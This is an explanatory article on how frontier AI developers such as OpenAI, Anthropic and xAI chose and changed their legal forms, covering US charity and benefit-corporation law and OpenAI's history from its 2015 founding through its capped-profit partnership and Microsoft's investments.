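# How frontier AI developers changed their legal forms, 2015–2026

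## The legal forms these companies have used

Several frontier AI developers changed their legal form between 2015 and 2026, some more than once. OpenAI began as a charity, set up a partnership under the charity's control, and later turned that business into a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combined a benefit corporation with a trust, and xAI started as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. Google develops AI inside an ordinary for-profit company.

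A company's legal form determines what its directors must pursue (the purpose duty), who can elect and remove them (the control right), and who has a claim on the profit, through dividends or the proceeds of a sale (the economic right). In a corner shop, one person holds all three. AI developers have separated them, giving control rights to one group and economic rights to another, while the directors owe duties to people who hold neither.

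The choice of legal form may not matter much. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their structure. The law gives some reason to take this claim about their conduct seriously, because most of these forms permit a board to put its mission first but few require it to.

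### Charities

A nonprofit corporation of the kind OpenAI used has no owners and is exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Its directors must pursue the charitable purposes in its charter, and there are no stockholders to elect them. Some charities have voting members, but in many the sitting directors choose their successors. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a majority of such a board can rewrite the charter on its own unless the charter requires members' approval.

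The word "nonprofit" is slightly misleading, because a charity can charge for its products, run a surplus, pay competitive salaries and own a profitable business. However, federal tax law bars any part of a charity's net earnings from going to a private shareholder or individual. A charity can pay its founder reasonably for work, but it cannot give the founder a share of the profits. This is a serious handicap for a company that needs a great deal of computing power, since a charity can ask for donations or borrow but has no shares to sell. To bring in investors, it has to create a separate company for them to invest in.

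The charity's assets must also stay dedicated to their charitable purpose, because donors gave money for that purpose and taxpayers in effect added to it through the tax exemption. To qualify for the exemption, a charity must commit in advance that its assets will go to another exempt purpose, or to government, if it dissolves. It may sell assets, but it should get fair value, and the same restriction applies to the proceeds. So the directors cannot simply declare the charity a business and hand out shares in it. A lawsuit alleging that someone diverted charitable assets in this way is a charitable trust claim.

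A charity's legal form, trust or corporation, partly determines how tightly its original purpose binds it. For trusts, the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) forbids altering or eliminating the purpose except through set procedures. One is cy pres, in which a court redirects property to a related use when, for example, the original purpose has become unlawful. A charitable corporation's board can amend its charter, but lawyers disagree about how far an amendment applies to money the charity already holds.

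State attorneys general enforce these rules on behalf of the public, which is a charity's beneficiary but cannot represent itself in court. They are the principal regulators of charities, according to *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), a yearly survey from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school. They can investigate, object to a transaction, and sue to recover assets. Donors usually cannot sue over a gift they made outright, though courts make exceptions, for instance where the donor attached conditions. But attorneys general have limited capacity. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI received scrutiny as much because of its size and visibility as because of any system of enforcement. A small charity that drifts from its mission may escape scrutiny altogether.

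### Partnerships and ordinary corporations

A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs it, and limited partners, who put in money and normally stay out of management. A limited liability company (LLC) has members and, often, a manager. In both forms, the partners or members set most of the rules by agreement. Delaware law lets them reduce or remove the duties that managers would otherwise owe them, but not the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. They can therefore settle all three questions in almost any way they like. They can put a charity in charge, rank a mission above profit, and cap investors' returns at a fixed multiple, as OpenAI's "capped-profit" arrangement did from 2019. The drawbacks are that outsiders usually cannot read the agreement and that the people who signed it can change it.

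Delaware law supplies more of the rules for an ordinary corporation. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own explanation of its corporate law, describes directors as owing loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Stockholders elect the directors and receive the profit, but directors have wide discretion over how to seek it. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors made it carefully and in good faith and most of them had no conflict of interest. Courts generally enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence.

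This is looser than the popular idea that a company must maximize profit every quarter. A board can spend heavily on safety, turn down a contract or give money away, but only if it can connect the choice to the long-term good of the corporation and its stockholders.

### The benefit corporation in Delaware and Nevada

Delaware tried to move that limit with the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with stockholders that can pay dividends and list its shares like any other. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter leaves ordinary corporate law in place and adds a few sections to it. More than forty states now have some version of the form. The Grunin Center could verify close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records, but that count excludes Delaware, which publishes no usable list and is probably one of the main hubs.

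A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute sets no weights for these interests, so a board can heavily favor either profit or the mission and still meet this requirement.

Section 365 also gives directors strong protection. They owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit or to those whom the company affects. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very low bar. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, which matters at companies where directors may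 hold very valuable shares.

The legislature strengthened the protection in 2020. Delaware companies can free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The original PBC act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013), let a company provide in its charter that a disinterested failure to balance counted as neither disloyalty nor bad faith. *House Bill No. 341* (2020) made that the default, so a company that wants stricter treatment must now write that into its charter.

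Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a listed company, the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock, an amount that perhaps a handful of investors hold. If the same company listed its shares, $2 million would be enough, so going public lets far more stockholders sue over the mission. Users, the general public, and employees without enough stock cannot sue under the section, and the subchapter gives the attorney general no special role.

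Together, these provisions leave a board mostly free to decide how to meet its duty to balance interests. In early 2026 the Pentagon offered broadly similar contracts to Anthropic and OpenAI, both benefit corporations. Anthropic refused because of concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI signed on terms it described as having stronger guardrails. The Grunin Center concluded that the benefit corporation form had not constrained the companies in that episode. Nothing in section 365 suggests that it should have, since a board could defend either decision as a way of balancing those interests.

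Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2026), by contrast, every benefit corporation has the purpose of creating a general public benefit, meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, measured against a third party's standard. It may also add specific benefits. Directors must consider how their decisions affect listed interests, including those of shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. They need not rank any of these above the others unless the company has stated that it gives priority to a specific benefit. "Consider" is arguably weaker than "balance". Nevada directors, too, owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such, and they are not liable for damages if the company fails to produce the benefit.

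Nevada allows more people to sue, including the company itself, any director, a shareholder with 2% of a class or series, the holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else whom the articles or bylaws authorize. A director who loses a vote on safety could therefore go to court without owning shares. Nevada has no alternative threshold in dollars for listed companies, so a shareholder of even a very large public company needs the full 2%. The corporation never owes damages for failing to create the benefit, but a court can make the defendant pay the plaintiff's expenses if the failure to comply was unjustified.

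Delaware and Nevada also have different disclosure rules. A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, using standards adopted by its own board. It need not publish the report or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Nevada requires an annual report, which need not be audited. The report must assess the company against the third-party standard and include a statement from the board on whether the company fell materially short. If the company has a website, it must post the report there.

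### Getting into the form, and out again

A company's legal duty to pursue a stated purpose is only as strong as the barriers to removing it. Delaware made removal much easier over seven years, but Nevada has not made a similar change.

| Rule | Vote to become a benefit corporation | Vote to stop being one | Do non-voting shares count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, 2013 | 90% of each class | Two-thirds of each class | Yes |
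| Delaware, as of 2019 | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote | No |
| Delaware, since July 2020 | Majority of the stock entitled to vote | Majority of the stock entitled to vote | Only if the change harms that class's own rights |
| Nevada | Two-thirds of each class and series | Two-thirds of each class and series | Yes |

The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows the middle stage. The 2020 act then repealed the special votes, so PBCs fell under the general rule for charter amendments, which requires the board to propose the change and a majority of the voting stock to approve it. The act also removed a special appraisal right that let stockholders who had not agreed to the company becoming a PBC have a court value their shares and make the company pay for them. Goodwin's *New Amendment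 to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, describes that right as a frequent deterrent to conversion, particularly where it might have meant cash payments. Nevada still gives dissenting stockholders a buyout when a company adopts the form.

The reform was meant to make the form easier to adopt, and it probably did, but it also reduced the vote required to leave it. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and outside investors hold most of a non-voting class. In Delaware today, if the board cooperates, the founder can end the company's benefit status without any other shareholder's vote. Under the 2019 rule, 60% would have fallen short of the required two-thirds. In Nevada, the non-voting investors can vote on this question even though their shares normally carry no vote, and a little over a third of their class can block the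 change.

A Delaware company's charter can require a larger vote than the statute does, and under the Delaware Code only that same larger vote can then remove the requirement. Two PBCs can therefore differ a great deal in how firmly their missions are protected, and the difference is clear only from their charters. In Nevada, the articles cannot set the required vote below two-thirds.

Delaware bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot be absorbed into one through a merger. It can own shares in a PBC, in which case the charity and its restricted assets continue to exist.

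### Separating votes from money

Share classes, rather than any of these purpose rules, largely determine who controls the company. A Delaware corporation can issue several classes of stock, and the Delaware Code requires its charter to set out the powers and rights of each. Under section 212 of the Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, in which case a "majority" of the stock means a majority of the votes.

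A company might have 100 million shares of equal value. Investors own 90 million Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder owns 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder then has a tenth of the economic value but 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to choose the whole board if all the shares vote together. The class letters have no fixed legal meaning, so "Class N" at one company can be the opposite of "Class N" at another.

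A charter can go further and assign control of the board directly. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter allows it to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and to give some directors more votes than others. That class could consist of a single share with no claim on profits.

A PBC can do all of this, because ordinary corporate law still applies to it. One person can lawfully control a benefit corporation. The balancing duty falls on the directors, whom the controlling holder picks. If the controller makes a deal with the company, the controller and the directors are protected from a lawsuit over it only if disinterested directors on a committee approve it, disinterested stockholders approve it, or it is fair. Taking the company private requires more. These rules protect minority investors' money but do little for the mission.

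A company can also give control to someone with no financial stake, for example through a purpose trust, which exists to serve a stated purpose and need not have any beneficiary. The company issues the trust a special class of shares that can elect some or all of the directors but entitles it to little or no money. The trust agreement requires the trustees to serve the stated purpose. The directors they elect still owe the duties set by the company's legal form, so the trustees can choose and replace directors but cannot order the board to do anything.

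A trust like this is sturdier than a promise from the founders in one respect, because a charter amendment that weakens the rights of the special class needs that class's consent under the general amendment rule. The trust agreement is the weaker part. The trust has no beneficiaries who could complain, so Delaware law relies on an "enforcer" named in the agreement or, failing that, appointed by a court, and the agreement can give that person the exclusive right to sue. Drafters also have great freedom over the other terms. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) restates the trust law to say that an agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate the general rules on trustees. How much protection a trust provides therefore depends heavily on who can amend its agreement.

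### One decision before three boards

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would earn $500 million over the next six months. The board votes to delay its release by six months to run more safety tests. Every director has read the evidence, and none has a personal stake in the outcome.

If the developer is a charity, its directors need only show that delaying a model's release serves the charity's purpose. The lost revenue reduces the money available for that purpose, since nobody was going to receive it as profit. The attorney general could challenge the decision, as could a sitting director in some states, but it is hard to see why either would. Releasing the model early to please commercial partners would be riskier.

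Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) who meet the ownership threshold could sue the board for giving too little weight to their financial interests. They would almost certainly lose, because the decision not to release the model immediately was informed and disinterested, and many sensible people would approve it. The same reasoning would have protected the board if it had released the model immediately, and users whom a dangerous model might harm could not have sued to enforce the board's duty to balance their interests against those of stockholders.

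Any stockholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation can sue on the company's behalf over a safety delay, because Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits. An open casebook on H2O contrasts this with the rule for PBCs. The board should still win if its reasons include liability, regulation or the company's reputation, all of which bear on stockholders' long-term interests. It is more vulnerable if the minutes record that the delay will permanently cost stockholders money and that the directors chose it for humanity's sake. A PBC board could safely record the same reasoning, but this difference matters only in a narrow set of cases, because most safety delays have some business justification.

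In either kind of corporation, an unhappy investor with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove the directors without going to court or giving a reason, and elect others who will release the model. If the board has staggered terms, removal usually requires cause. Where a trust's special shares elected the directors, the trustees have the power to remove them. At a charity whose board picks its own members, no outsider has this power.

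## OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015–2018

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity, the strictest of these forms. Their co-founders were Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher. Within two years all four were discussing how to add a business to the charity.

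### The founding documents

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), sent to California's registry of charities, includes a copy. The corporation's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" gave the board broad discretion over when to do so. The clause does not mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. OpenAI added AGI to its purpose in April 2020 and removed the words about open source, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

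OpenAI's certificate of incorporation dedicated its property irrevocably to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its income or assets. It also ruled out capital stock, so no one could own any part of OpenAI. Under the bylaws, the sitting directors were the only members. They elected and removed directors and voted on changes to the certificate, so a handful of people could rewrite OpenAI's purpose. The registration form lists Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark as directors, but not Brockman or Sutskever.

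In its December 11 announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented the nonprofit form as a way to do research free from financial obligations and to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and the founders wanted a leading institution that, when it did, would put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. They had also concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI and that a foundation should own it, according to the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

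Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI was founded. In an email of November 20, 2015, which OpenAI (2024) later released, he told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The plan at that point apparently gave researchers Y Combinator stock as well as a salary from the nonprofit, and Musk thought this muddied their incentives. The founders were therefore already looking for shares to offer staff, and had to use those of another organization.

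OpenAI applied for tax exemption on September 1, 2016, and received it on November 3. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the tax authorities that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations or play a role in developing commercial products. It also promised to make its research freely available and intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in OpenAI changing its plans later, as long as it reported the change on its annual tax returns, which it did.

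In private, the founders were already less committed to openness than the application implied. Sutskever had written to Musk in January 2016 that as AGI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk had answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) disclosed the exchange after Musk first sued.

### Pledges and gifts

OpenAI announced at its launch that its founders and other backers had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them this would sound hopeless, urged them to announce $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI's 2025 court filing, the charity received about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, roughly 13% of the announced amount.

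Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. According to the court order on FindLaw, he gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. The remaining $25 million or so equals roughly five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017. The money first went through YC.org, a nonprofit that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later it went through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money while the donor advises on where it should go. These routes may help explain why TechCrunch, in an investigation reported by The Tribune, could trace only about $15 million to Musk in official filings.

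Musk has given varying figures for his donations to OpenAI. In 2023 he claimed $100 million and later said about $50 million. In his first lawsuit, in 2024, he put the total at more than $44 million, which was consistent with the "less than $45M" OpenAI gave in its response that March. At the 2026 trial, he testified to about $38 million. The reason for the $6 million difference from the lawsuit's figure is unclear. Musk also gave some Teslas, which came up at trial according to Courthouse News, but they probably don't account for a difference that large.

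Musk received no shares for his donations, whatever their total. He also had no contract setting terms for the gifts, as he acknowledged in testimony covered by Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on OpenAI's mission and its corporate charter.

### The cost of computing

By mid-2017 the founders thought they needed far more computing power than they had planned for. Sutskever explained in a June email that a large cluster of chips had previously let a laboratory run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so small laboratories could keep up with Google. Researchers had now learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and he reckoned that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. In July OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for most of this work, and Sutskever estimated that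 the research group Google Brain had around 100,000.

The emails and notes that OpenAI later published contain several estimates of what all this would cost.

| Date | Estimate | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | $100 million | Altman and Brockman's original fundraising plan |
| July 2017 | Up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs | An increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs |
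| July 2017 | Under $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI |
| November 2017 | Up to $150 million | OpenAI's needs for 2018 |
| December 2018 | Billions of dollars a year | Musk's minimum for competing with Google |

Donors could have paid for the extra GPUs only by giving much more than before. The upper estimate for 2018 alone was more than the charity received in five years, and $10 billion was about 75 times that five-year total.

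Investors had the money OpenAI needed, but as a charity it had no shares to sell them. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had approached were willing to donate, and that they had a "very large appetite" for investing. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return and would not simply donate billions.

Relying on donations also made hiring harder. OpenAI had 55 people in July 2017, and by January 2018 Brockman wanted 900 by the end of 2020. He wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. Technology companies could offer recruits shares that might rise in value, while OpenAI had to compete using salaries paid from donations.

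### The fight over control

Musk told his co-founders in November 2017 that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions. That share of the funding gave him no extra votes in a charity, but it could have given him a majority in a company that sold shares. To add a for-profit, the founders therefore had to decide who would control OpenAI, a question they had been able to leave open while it was only a charity.

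At first, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed on the direction. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and the other two shared this view. Brockman proposed a for-profit for research and hardware, starting in 2018. On August 11, after OpenAI's system beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that this was the "triggering event" for the next step.

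On a call in September, the founders compared an ordinary corporation with a benefit corporation, which they called a "B-corp". Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary corporation alongside the nonprofit because nothing would bind it to the mission, and Musk agreed that a new entity bound in that way sounded better. Musk's lawyers later quoted his words on this call about an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" to argue that he had wanted OpenAI to remain charitable. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the full sentence, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to a philanthropic enterprise in corporate form. He also wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". OpenAI chose which notes to publish, but the fuller version is hard to reconcile with a commitment to a charity alone. Musk then had his wealth manager set up a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial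 Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which was registered on September 15.

The terms were harder to settle. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the equity. According to OpenAI, he also insisted on being chief executive. In an email on September 13, he proposed that his class of preferred stock appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats elected by the common stockholders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to as many as 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes.

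Under this plan, adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four of the seven seats, his appointees could have blocked any new director, so his control would have shrunk only with their agreement.

Brockman and Sutskever raised a broader version of this worry on September 20. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They admitted that they had not objected sooner because they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. They also questioned why Altman cared so much about the chief executive's title. Musk replied the same day that they should either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool providing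 "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

At the 2026 trial, both men gave explanations that fit these emails. Musk said he had felt entitled to initial control and the largest shareholding because he had supplied much of the early money, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Altman testified that the co-founders believed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

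The founders' plans after the breakdown are more contested. According to OpenAI, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever in October to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. They never accepted. In private notes on November 6, Brockman ranked a benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third. He wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie".

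According to the court order, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit structure. OpenAI says Brockman worried about accepting Musk's conditions in bad faith and never accepted them. Brockman's notes support part of this defense, since they show he was still undecided, but his assurances to Musk were more favorable to the nonprofit than his private views. A federal jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

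### Tesla and Musk's departure

After the plan for a benefit corporation stalled, the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018. By January 31 he had rejected it, writing that it would result in a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI, and the other founders had also become less enthusiastic.

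Musk preferred a merger with Tesla. In early February he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called this "exactly right". According to OpenAI, a merger would have immediately provided a budget of $1 billion. It would presumably also have given employees Tesla shares, but it would have placed the research under directors who owed their duties to Tesla's stockholders. Brockman and Sutskever had raised this conflict in September, when the group was considering buying a chip company through Tesla. OpenAI says its team also did not want to work at Tesla.

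Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018. He told staff that he believed only Tesla could raise enough money for advanced AI, and that OpenAI should pursue its own way of raising billions of dollars. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and after leaving the board he paid almost $10 million more toward the rent, about a quarter of his total giving.

### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, its last general statement of purpose before it created a for-profit. The mission was now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close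 to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

In the Charter, OpenAI also said it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit, but it did not promise to remain a nonprofit. The Charter was a policy statement separate from the certificate of incorporation, so it did not change the legal restrictions on the charity's assets.

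### Conviction or recruiting tool

There is decent evidence that the founders meant the nonprofit structure to constrain them. They chose it after Musk had suggested a more conventional structure, and they gave up any personal claim on assets that might become very valuable. Brockman and Sutskever later jeopardized a deal that would have made them rich, because they feared what one person might do with AGI. Brockman also wrote in his private notes that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

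But the nonprofit form was also useful. After explaining its goal and structure in the launch announcement, OpenAI said it hoped this was what "matters most to the best in the field", which reads like a pitch to researchers who could earn more elsewhere. On the September 2017 call, Musk wanted to change the structure without losing the "moral high ground". Four months later, Brockman called it "our biggest tool" and listed trying to remain a nonprofit as one way to keep it. His notes also show an interest in money, with a September 2017 entry that reads, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

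The founders probably cared about the mission but treated the charity as one way of pursuing it. Once they had seen the estimates for computing, none of them defended a nonprofit without a business as a matter of principle. Musk and Altman both endorsed the nonprofit in September 2017, but only after talks on creating a for-profit company had collapsed. The talks ended over who would control the new company. All four founders in the talks had been willing to let investors profit from it.

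OpenAI's charitable status constrained its leaders, whatever their motives. Brockman saw no way to turn the charity into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". OpenAI instead built a separate business under the charity and announced it in March 2019 as a capped-profit partnership.

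## OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, 2019–2024

OpenAI registered a limited partnership, OpenAI L.P., in Delaware in September 2018, seven months after Musk left the board, and announced it in March 2019. The existing charity's directors controlled the partnership. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the charity.

OpenAI said it formed the partnership because of the cost of competing. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that balanced raising capital with serving its mission. It later said it had estimated at the time that it would need about $10 billion. The founders had nearly set up a benefit corporation in 2017, which could also have raised capital by selling shares. But a benefit corporation's directors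 would have had to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, while a partnership could put the mission first.

Altman gave much the same reason in private. In October 2022 he told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise the capital OpenAI needed and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Others who saw the plans early were less impressed. Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, read the draft terms in August 2018 and called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew what it was planning. In an email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, he wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI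 could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### The charity as general partner

OpenAI's charity ran the partnership through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., which was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, with economic rights but, as Fortune reported, no vote on how management ran the business. The charity's board still chose its own members, so investors in the partnership could not elect or remove directors.

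OpenAI also restricted its directors' financial stakes in the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the partnership. The other five included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. Altman told Musk that he planned to take no equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted".

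The partnership's first duty was to advance the 2018 Charter, even if investors lost some or all of their stake. Everyone who invested or took equity had to sign an agreement accepting this. Under the August 2018 term sheet, the directors also owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit. The duty to advance the Charter was stricter than any purpose requirement in a benefit corporation statute. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain later pointed out that OpenAI created the duty by contract, and the parties to a contract can change it. OpenAI had left room for such a change by writing in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed.

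OpenAI reorganized its business into layers of companies around the time of Microsoft's largest investment. It formed OpenAI Global, LLC on December 28, 2022, and converted the original partnership into an LLC on January 23, 2023, according to a 2025 OpenAI court filing. The table draws on TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* and Domdomegg's *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart compiled from court and company filings.

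| Company | What it did after the 2023 changes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity, with the board at the top |
| OpenAI GP, L.L.C. | Gave the charity control of the companies below |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Pooled the interests of the charity, employees and most investors |
| OAI Corporation | Linked the holding company to OpenAI Global |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The capped-profit company, in which Microsoft held a minority interest |
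| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | The original partnership under a new name |

Microsoft therefore invested at a lower level of OpenAI's corporate structure than other investors did. A California filing by OpenAI (2026) still listed Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global.

Employees held their interests through another pair of companies, both called Aestas. Under the April 2023 agreement (Aestas, 2023), a quarter of a member's units normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly installments over the next three. Members could not transfer units without the company's consent, and on paper they had no power over OpenAI's management. Anyone who left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units.

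### Investing "in the spirit of a donation"

In a purple box at the top of its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose their money and never see a return. It said that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure how much money would matter once AGI existed. The term sheet also stated that OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. When OpenAI reorganized, it carried the warning over into the operating agreement of OpenAI Global.

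The warning would have made it very hard for an investor who had signed these terms to sue the board for choosing research or safety over profit. In November 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and sending them away. In the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the investors complain but have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms.

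### How the cap worked

For each investor, the rule comes down to a choice between two numbers:

**payout = the lesser of (s × D) and (c × I)**

Here D is the total the company distributes, s is the investor's share of distributions, I is the amount invested, and c is the cap multiple. Anything the investor would have received above c × I goes to the charity. This simplifies the actual agreements, which set an order of payment among different groups.

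OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that $10 million bought a 1% share of distributions, it would value the whole company at $1 billion.

| Total distributed | 1% of the total | Investor receives | Excess to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | None |
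| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

For an investor who bought 1% of OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation, the cap has no effect until the company has distributed $100 billion. More generally, the cap takes effect once total distributions reach 100 times the company's value when the investor bought in. If later funding rounds cut the investor's share to 0.5%, the threshold doubles to $200 billion. The reported $20 billion valuation that Musk complained about to Altman in October 2022 was a fifth of the lower threshold.

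For early investors, the cap would have made no difference even if OpenAI had become a spectacular success by ordinary business standards. TechCrunch reported on the day of the announcement that some people worried OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. OpenAI answered that AGI would produce orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and employees, and that nearly all of that value would then go to the charity. The cap in effect determined who would own the proceeds of AGI. OpenAI also expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk to investors fell.

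Sutskever still described the arrangement as temporary in April 2023. He said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed investors and employees.

### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. It received a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Kahn reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) that the investment was not part of the first round and that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap. Some of the money was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing.

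Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, did not think the cap would cost the company much. She told colleagues that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from its cloud business than from any capped return. The cap did not apply to cloud income, so Microsoft could profit from OpenAI without limit as long as OpenAI kept buying its services.

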